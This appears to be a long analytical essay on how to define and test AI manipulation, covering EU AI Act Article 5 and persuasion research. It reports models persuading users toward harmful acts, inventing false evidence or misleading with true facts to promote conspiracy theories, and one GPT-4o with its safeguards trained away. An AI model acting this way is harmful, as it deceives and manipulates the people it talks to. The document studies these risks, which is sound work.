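Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about recent crashes, all of them real. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that manipulation doesn't require lies. An assessor who checks the message sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong with it. But selecting facts can't be wrong in itself, because everyone who argues a case leaves things out. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list but don't say how much omission is too much. The best test is whether a missing fact would overturn the conclusion the message invites. The tiny share of flights that crash would do so here. This test works well when the missing fact is common knowledge. In an argument about rent control, the two sides will disagree about which missing facts would overturn the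 conclusion, and an assessor may have to take a side.

Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work partly through fear and disgust, and they may give a smoker no new information. A classifier that flagged every appeal to fear would flag them, though few people would call them manipulative. Noggle's theory gives a good reason not to flag them, since smoking is dangerous and fear of it is appropriate. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for this by defining fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers. The assessor still has to judge how much fear is warranted. The medical evidence is clear enough to decide this for smoking, but people may disagree about how much fear a new tax or technology warrants.

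Susser and colleagues give a different reason for thinking the warnings aren't manipulative, which is that anyone can see who put them there and why. They imagine the public learning that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. People would rightly feel manipulated, even though the packets would look the same. An assessor who sees only a model's messages could miss this kind of manipulation.

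An open guilt trip is a harder case for the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, which Klenk takes up, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. All weekend he tells her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She feels terrible and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues say that blatant guilt trips are not manipulation. In their view, Janice could see the pressure, so either she gave in to a bad reason or, if she couldn't resist, her father coerced her. Klenk replies that manipulation is sometimes open, and ordinary usage seems to support him.

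In the original 1996 version of Noggle's theory, the test for an emotion is whether the *manipulator* thinks it is appropriate. The father in Barnhill's example sincerely believes that his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by this test he surprisingly does not appear to be manipulating her. It is hard to see how to apply this test to a language model, which may have no view about how guilty anyone should feel.

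A list of tactics can handle the case by dropping the secrecy requirement and counting undeserved guilt wherever it appears. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* comes close to this, treating covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. The assessor still has to separate the guilt trip from a fair point, because the parents' worry is real and Janice might want to take it into account. Repeating the worry all weekend gives her no reason beyond the one she got from the first mention, and only makes her feel worse.

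The last case is an attempt that fails. The banking chatbot warns a customer that her children will suffer for her caution, and she laughs and closes the app. Susser and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, no manipulation has taken place. On their view, manipulating is more like deceiving, which succeeds only if someone ends up with a false belief, than like lying, which a person can do without being believed. Klenk objects that this makes the manipulator's wrongdoing depend on the victim's alertness, or on luck.

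Susser and colleagues avoid the problem by focusing on manipulative *practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This suits a developer, who has to judge a model before releasing it to the public.

It is less clear that the failed attempt harmed the customer. If all manipulation involves process harm, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, then it did. But El-Sayed and colleagues describe process harm as bypassing or countering someone's reasoning, and the customer who laughed seems to have reasoned well. A better argument for counting her case is that the same message will reach other customers, some of them anxious or lonely, and one failure is little evidence of how they will react. This argument is convincing for tactics that work on some people. But if a tactic worked on nobody, no reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation,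 so even a definition based on practices needs some evidence about effects.

### Counting tactics and attempts

Researchers who count tactics often leave the judging to a second language model, as Akbulut and colleagues did for their eight cues. Another example is a test of "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer users against their own intentions, such as a subscription that is easy to start and very hard to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for six of them in chatbots:

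- favouring the developer's own products
- feigning friendship to keep people using the chatbot
- telling users what they want to hear
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

They wrote 660 prompts with the help of language models and gave them to 14 chatbots, all from 2024 or earlier. Three judge models assessed each of the 9,240 responses. On average, the dark pattern a prompt tested for appeared 48% of the time. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and telling users what they wanted to hear was the least common, at 13%. Averages for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

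These figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet dark patterns, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns. The figures are more useful for comparing models, and models from the same developer did score similarly. But the judges were not entirely neutral, since Google's Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did. The test also counts some harmful behaviour that isn't manipulation, such as giving a criminal the advice he asks for.

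No users took part in *DarkBench*, so it cannot show whether any of these patterns changes what people do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a way to test this. Its designers planted dark patterns at five fixed points in otherwise natural conversations and followed each with a decision, such as whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion, so they could see whether people chose what the chatbot steered them toward.

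*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI that instead counts attempts to persuade. An attempt is any message that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. Attempts count regardless of tactic, so a calm, factual case for joining a terrorist group counts the same as one full of threats, and so does an honest case for cake over pie. Whether a result is alarming depends on the topic. The test therefore measures a model's willingness to argue for something harmful, and shows only indirectly whether the model would manipulate anyone.

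The test has 600 topics in six groups of 100, ranging from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to acts such as torture and mass murder. The researchers tell one model to persuade a user, and a second model plays the user, who starts out firmly opposed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human researchers 84% of the time. On harmless factual topics, though, the humans' agreement with each other was only slightly better than chance, perhaps because stating a fact and arguing for it can look much the same.

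The judge was poor at grading how hard a model was trying. When Kowal and colleagues gave it a 100-step scale, it overused certain scores, such as 85. They therefore count only whether an attempt occurred, so a weak attempt and a skilful one score the same.

Every model the researchers compared argued for the harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user about 30% of the time, while several others nearly always refused. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safety training had evidently covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one.

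Some developers have since closed much of this gap. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cutting two sentences from the instructions, one presenting the task as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%. Having the model reason more before each answer had a much larger effect, lowering the rate from about 90% with little reasoning to about 25%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed near zero at both reasoning levels.

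## Definitions that require both a tactic and a harm

Under the third position, a model is dangerous only if it manipulates people and harms them by doing so. This excludes an honest health campaign that persuades thousands of people to take their medicine, as well as an employer's fake scam emails that teach staff what real ones look like. Such a narrow definition suits rules with severe consequences, such as the EU's ban on harmful manipulation, under which a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

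The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is the most fully worked-out definition of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) is the most detailed guide to both. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

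### The elements of the EU's ban

Suppose an investment firm's chatbot falsely tells Elena, who is 79, that the government will freeze pensioners' bank accounts at midnight. The chatbot urges her to move her €40,000 of savings into the firm's property fund before then. She does, and loses most of the money.

The ban applies when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, so it can cover both the firm and the developer of its chatbot. Under Article 5(1)(a), the system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images flashed too quickly to notice. The Act doesn't define the other two. The European Commission interprets manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting a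 bias or psychological weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The story about frozen accounts is deceptive, and the midnight deadline is manipulative because it plays on Elena's fear and leaves her no time to check.

A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody at the firm planned it. The Commission accepts that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned it good ratings during training. But it exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and it may also exempt falsehoods that a model makes up by accident. An assessor would probably struggle to tell an incidental tactic from one the model learned in training, since the developer may have wanted neither.

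The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which might include a guilt trip like the one Janice's father used.

The technique must also aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. The chatbot distorted Elena's behaviour because she would otherwise have left her money in the bank. Authorities usually consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. The distortion need not have happened yet, as long as it is likely. If Elena had dismissed the chatbot's story, the firm could still be in breach, because the ban applies to the system and other customers might believe the same story.

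Article 5(1)(a) requires the technique to distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. For the Commission, an informed decision requires an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting the person's behaviour. Elena thought that one of her options was about to disappear, so she could not compare them properly. A bad bet by a customer who understood the fund's risks would not by itself show such impairment, even if he lost just as much.

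Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing most of one's savings at 79 surely qualifies. If heavy losses were likely when the chatbot recommended the fund, this condition would be met even if the fund had unexpectedly doubled in value. If the chatbot had instead used the same lie to move Elena's money into a safe government bond that paid more than her bank, it would have manipulated her just as much, but the ban would probably not apply.

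Article 5(1)(b) requires the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of a manipulative technique. For Elena's age to count, the chatbot has to exploit a weakness that comes with it, such as a declining ability to follow complicated financial information. The Commission gives deceptive investment schemes aimed at older people as an example. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof that the chatbot impaired Elena's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups are legally presumed to be less able to protect themselves already. It is the natural fit if the chatbot singles out older customers, whereas Article 5(1)(a) fits better if the chatbot tells every customer the same lie. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under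 Article 5(1)(a).

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission allows to appeal to emotions as well as reason. The system should be open about its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to judge it for themselves. For example, a company may analyse customers' emotions to support them better if they know about it, but it is manipulating them if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques on students who have freely agreed to them. Advertising is not manipulative in itself.

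Some cases fall between these descriptions. A chatbot funded by an industry group might use accurate figures to argue against a new tax without disclosing the funding. This is less open than the Commission's model of persuasion, but it doesn't clearly involve a manipulative or deceptive technique.

The Commission also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both. This is true of many cases, but it is a poor test of whether a tactic is manipulative. If a tactic counts as manipulative partly because it hurts someone, the definition's two parts are no longer independent, and a harmful result could make an honest sales pitch look manipulative in hindsight.

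The harm requirement matters most when a system manipulates people for their own good, because a mechanism-based definition would still flag it. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some stress and discomfort, but the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it, so the ban does not apply. The ban also does not apply to security training that imitates scam emails and exploits the same biases as real scams.

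The training exercise is easy to accept, since its purpose is to teach staff to recognise the trick. The smoking chatbot is more troubling, because its users might never learn how it influenced them. Akbulut and colleagues would count this as process harm even if the users end up healthier. A supporter of the two-part definition can agree that this is wrong without wanting to punish it as severely as the theft of someone's savings. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data, still apply.

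### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help them comply. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to analysing each "systemic risk" from a model, setting criteria for what is acceptable and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, sets out these commitments in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition.

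Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four main systemic risks, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the definition in full. The risk is that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, across large numbers of people or among those who make especially important decisions. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people don't know about or cannot reasonably detect. It also says that such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

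| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
| Effect | Material distortion of behaviour, as aim or result | Same | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs |
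| Impaired decision | Required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Same | Possible damage to democracy and fundamental rights |
| Scale | One victim can be enough | One victim can be enough | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The Code keeps the term "distortion" and extends it to beliefs. It no longer requires an impaired decision, and it barely requires a bad tactic, because it counts persuasion, which can be honest. Its scope therefore depends almost entirely on what "distortion" means. A chatbot that wins over millions of voters with accurate figures poses this risk if distortion means any large, deliberate shift, but not if it means damage to people's reasoning. The broader reading brings the Code close to a belief-change definition.

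Some critics wanted the Code to be more specific. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) recommends naming concrete threats to elections, such as deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would be easier to test against but would miss unforeseen threats.

In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 without changing the wording of points (a) and (b). It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the amendments do not suspend the existing prohibitions or the duties on general-purpose models.

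### What developers have to fill in

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI's signature is slightly odd because the Code covers harmful manipulation, and in April 2025, before signing, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely. xAI's own testing also covers harmful manipulation.

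The Code does not give the companies that sign it a threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer to show what a company's policy under the Code might look like. For cyber attacks, METR proposes a specific level, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, it quotes the Code and notes that someone should define a measurable level, but the space for that level is blank in both the August and November 2025 versions.

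METR suggests safeguards, such as publishing the model's standing instructions and working with social media platforms to limit uses that would undermine democratic processes. It also suggests two studies as possible templates for testing, including Anthropic's 2024 experiment, and both measure how persuasive AI-written text is. A developer that based its tests on these studies would measure only belief change, not whether the tactics were manipulative or the results harmful.

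### Do the EU texts define manipulation by its outcomes?

Akbulut and colleagues write that the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". They point out that Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when these cause significant harm or are likely to.

They are right about "only", but harm is just one necessary part of the definition. If Elena had lost her savings after reading an accurate and balanced brochure, the harm would have been the same, but the ban would not have applied. Their summary also leaves out the "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that Article 5(1)(a) names. The European Commission says that Article 5(1)(a) focuses mainly on the nature of the techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) on protecting vulnerable people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies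 the underlying goal of both bans as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Because likely harm is enough, a system can break the law before anyone has suffered a loss.

That reading has some merit. In practice, the harm requirement probably excludes more systems than any other, and the Commission expects "numerous cases" in which a system uses a banned kind of technique but falls short of significant harm. Still, Article 5 is more accurately described as a two-part definition whose harm requirement is hard to meet.

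Their description fits the Code better. The Code requires no particular tactic, and METR summarises systemic risks in general as ones that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm. But the result specified in the Code's definition is distorted behaviour or beliefs, not the harm that might follow.

### What a two-part test can miss

A dangerous model can fall outside a definition that requires both a tactic and a harm in two ways. The more worrying is by making an honest but one-sided argument. Elena would have ended up just as poor if her chatbot had told no lies and set no deadline, but had described the property fund's best years in detail and never mentioned that investors could lose everything.

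The law can address this version of the story. The Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions. Elena also could not make an informed decision without knowing about the risk. This reasoning works less well for politics, where a campaign can openly present accurate facts for one side and leave its opponents to supply the rest. Defenders of the two-part definition can reply that a free society should permit this, and that a rule against it would threaten newspapers and charities as well as chatbots. That is a strong argument against a legal ban, but a weaker one against a capability threshold, which leads a developer to add safeguards and does not stop anyone else from arguing.

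Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people most when they made many checkable claims, some of them false. A provider might also argue that the false claims were accidental and so fall outside the ban. The Commission limits this excuse to cases such as those where the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings, which include elections. The provider of a campaign chatbot would therefore find it hard to use this excuse, but the provider of a general assistant that someone happens to ask about politics might not.

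A two-part test is also hard to apply before release. Developers can observe what a model writes, but the harm depends on who uses it and what happens next. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to assess process harm as well as outcomes. Defenders of the test can reply that the words "reasonably likely" cover harm that hasn't happened yet. A toy can be judged unsafe before a child chokes on it, and the Commission similarly asks whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. This is a good reply for a product with a known purpose, like the investment firm's chatbot. But the developer of a general-purpose model has to anticipate thousands of products, most of which other companies will build, so its forecast of harm will be closer to guesswork.

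These definitions can also miss manipulation that does a small amount of harm to each of many people. Suppose a chatbot tricks two million people into paying €4 each for a service they don't want. Together they lose €8 million, but no individual loses enough to notice. Akbulut and colleagues raise the same concern, which is partly why they count harms well below the EU's standard in their experiments. The Commission's position is not entirely consistent. It treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether a harm is significant, but it also says that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". Under the second statement, Article 5 would not prohibit the €4 trick.

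It would probably still be illegal under EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm. Elections are harder to deal with in this way. The main harms the Commission lists under Article 5 are physical, psychological, financial and economic, though wider harm to society may accompany them. A voter whom a chatbot deceives into switching parties may suffer none of the four. The Code covers this gap because it concerns large populations and doesn't require any one voter to suffer a loss. But it doesn't say how many people make a population large or how much their beliefs must change, so a developer that relies on it has to choose a cut-off with as little evidence as a developer that measures only belief change.

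## When the same ability corrects conspiracy beliefs

A belief-change definition counts shifts in either direction, so it matters how far models can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that because believers often know a great deal about their theory, a general rebuttal may never address the particular evidence that convinced them. A language model can respond to that evidence directly. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs differently, by the needs they meet, such as a desire for certainty or control. If that explanation is right, facts should do little to change these beliefs.

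The researchers tested this in two experiments with about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. About 60% of them were then randomly assigned to a three-round conversation in which the model was given their reasons and argued against the theory. The rest, the control group, talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system or whether they preferred dogs to cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted a little over eight minutes on average.

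Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Each drop was about a fifth of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The conversations also reduced belief among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, though by only 5.8 points.

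The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change in their beliefs since the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't reply. Even if all of them had gone back to their old beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims from a representative set of conversations and found 127 true, one misleading and none false. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The model did not significantly reduce their belief, and its effect on them differed significantly from its effect on the other participants, but the group was too small to support many further conclusions.

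The paper's analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake added stray rows to the public dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the journal *Science*. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments, so the basic finding seems secure.

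### Whether facts carry the effect

People might have changed their minds because the model was patient and polite, or because they trusted a machine to be neutral. Later studies make the second explanation unlikely. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

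*Just the Facts* varied the main features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. The approach has also worked on antisemitic theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and on theories about events that were still unfolding (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). The result for unfolding events suggests that a model doesn't need years of published rebuttals.

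In the 2024 conversations, the model mostly offered evidence and alternative explanations, and made little attempt to meet psychological needs. But conversations also contain social cues, and Costello and colleagues could not fully separate these from the evidence. Kerem Oktar, a psychologist, told Nautilus that information alone is unlikely to have a large effect on beliefs that tie people to their family, religion or political group. The experiments can't rule this out for the most committed believers, such as people who attend conspiracy events, because participants were ordinary survey takers who had agreed to take part.

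Still, the evidence suggests that debunking works mainly through facts. That makes it a good example of rational persuasion, and a mechanism-based definition gives no reason to worry about it.

### The same models arguing for conspiracies

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models could also strengthen conspiracy beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Using undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. The experiments had no separate control group because people in earlier studies who talked about something unrelated had barely changed their beliefs.

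In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the other, the instructions required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers at FAR.AI had trained to drop nearly all its safeguards.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
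|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy beliefs as at correcting them. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already promoted conspiracies almost every time.

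The averages don't show that debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion convinced many people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

Participants in that experiment also rated the promoter's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be because the promoter agreed with something they already half believed. A developer who relied on user ratings to spot a misleading chatbot could therefore get the wrong answer.

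Telling GPT-4o to stay accurate cut the promotion effect by about two-thirds but did not significantly weaken debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model did not really promote the theory and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect, mainly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, such as listing real plane crashes to keep a friend off a flight.

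GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, behaved as if it had received the accuracy instruction, although the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When they told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

The researchers also corrected everyone a model had tried to convince of a conspiracy. They told these participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. In the fourth experiment, people who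 had heard the case against a conspiracy also got a correction, and their belief stayed down.

This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, from a model that had read the whole conversation. Someone deceived by a campaign chatbot is unlikely to get that kind of help. The two-month result also applies only to debunking. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone, they could not find out how long the new conspiracy beliefs would have lasted.

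### Does a good debunker count as dangerous?

These results lead to a simple objection to belief-change definitions:

1. A model is dangerous if it shifts people's beliefs by more than a set amount, whatever the means or direction.
2. A model can shift people's beliefs by more than that amount by giving them accurate evidence against a conspiracy theory.
3. Therefore, a model that is good at correcting false beliefs can count as dangerous.

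The first premise just states the definition, but the second depends on the amount. If it is 10 points, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it in both of the 2024 experiments. A developer could raise it to 30, which is more than any average shift in the table, but that would also exclude the models that promoted conspiracies. No cut-off for the average shift will reliably distinguish GPT-4o debunking conspiracies from GPT-4o promoting them, because the two effects are about the same size.

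Other measures can make the problem worse. A threshold based on how many people moved by 40 points would flag the debunker first, and one based on behaviour might too. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by about 22. Promotion raised the share willing to post in favour by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

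Defenders of the definition can accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. A capability threshold marks an ability that someone could misuse, and reaching it doesn't mean the model has done anything wrong. In biology, for example, knowing how a virus infects cells helps scientists design vaccines, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. So a developer may sensibly add safeguards to a model with expert knowledge of viruses, even if all its users so far have been vaccine researchers.

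Costello and colleagues likewise describe persuasive capacity as "fundamentally dual-use", and their results give this reply considerable support. Standard GPT-4o lowered belief in a conspiracy by 13 points, and raised it by almost the same amount when told to lie. The two effects were less closely matched for Claude, Gemini and Grok, but all three models had strong effects in both directions.

The guess would have been completely wrong for GPT-5.2. But the model's refusal to promote conspiracies is a safeguard, and nobody in these experiments tried to remove it. Without it, the model might promote them as effectively as the other models did. A developer setting a threshold for what a model could do if misused has to allow for that possibility.

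I find no gap in the logic of this reply, but acting on it could be expensive.

In biology, a developer can train a model to refuse a fairly narrow set of requests about dangerous pathogens and still help with most other work. Harmful persuasion is harder to separate from useful persuasion, because arguments that the moon landing was a hoax and arguments that it was real draw on the same fluency and speed and many of the same facts. A crude safeguard, such as making the model write short, bland replies or avoid the subject, would weaken both.

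Suppose a chatbot has 900 conversations a day that correct a false belief and 100 that spread one, and each shifts the person's belief by 12 points. Halving the chatbot's persuasiveness would prevent 600 points of damage a day but lose 5,400 points of benefit. This would be worthwhile only if a point of damage mattered more than nine times as much as a point of benefit. That might be true for a hoax about polling stations the day before an election, but it seems unlikely for a conspiracy theory about the moon landing.

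The accuracy instruction shows that a safeguard can do much better than this. But the experiment put it in the standing instructions, which a dishonest campaign would write for itself, so a developer would have to train the same habit into the model. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that this is possible, and the other three models show that it doesn't happen automatically. The dual-use reply therefore works best when developers respond to the threshold by making the model more truthful. If they usually respond by making models less persuasive, the objection still largely holds.

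### Counting only shifts toward falsehood

Another option is to count only the belief shifts that take people further from the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that could serve as a model for such a test. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers.

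Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money by getting them to choose a particular answer. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
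|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | – |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | 7.8 points higher |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | 12.2 points higher |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 7.8 points lower |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 15.1 points lower |

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and a partly different set of questions. The model raised people's accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. The larger drop doesn't prove that misleading people is easier than informing them because, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone who already gets 70% right has only 30 points to gain but 70 to lose.

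Quiz takers became warier. Claude's success rate at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with right answers did not fall significantly. People might notice if a model misled them all the time, but a model that was reliable on every subject except one would be harder to catch.

Claude may have outperformed the human persuaders partly because it sounded more certain, using more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Sounding certain is hard to classify as a bad tactic, because it misleads people only when the answer is wrong.

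Under an accuracy-sensitive threshold, a developer might call a model dangerous if, when instructed to mislead, it lowers people's accuracy by more than a paid human does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would meet this criterion, and its skill at steering people to right answers would not count toward it. This resolves the objection about debunkers. The threshold also covers paltering, because it is based on the accuracy of people's resulting beliefs rather than the truth of each sentence.

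It would change few verdicts, because most models that debunk well also mislead well. Of the models in the conspiracy experiments, only GPT-5.2 would clearly benefit. The difference is still useful, because a developer who had trained a model to resist spreading falsehoods would get some credit for it.

The measure misses deception that makes a person's beliefs more accurate. When GPT-4o had no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence, nearly 12% of its claims against conspiracies were false. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory because of fabricated evidence has a more accurate belief, but the model has still deceived them.

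### Who decides what is false

Most of the subjects that worry people lack the clear answers of a trivia quiz. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI system with access to the web rated 91% of participants' theories as false and 2% as true, leaving some in between. The theories ranged from the faked moon landing to the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If a model lowers someone's belief that the moon landing was faked from 50 to 10, it has plainly corrected them. The same drop in their belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory might leave them more confident than the evidence allows.

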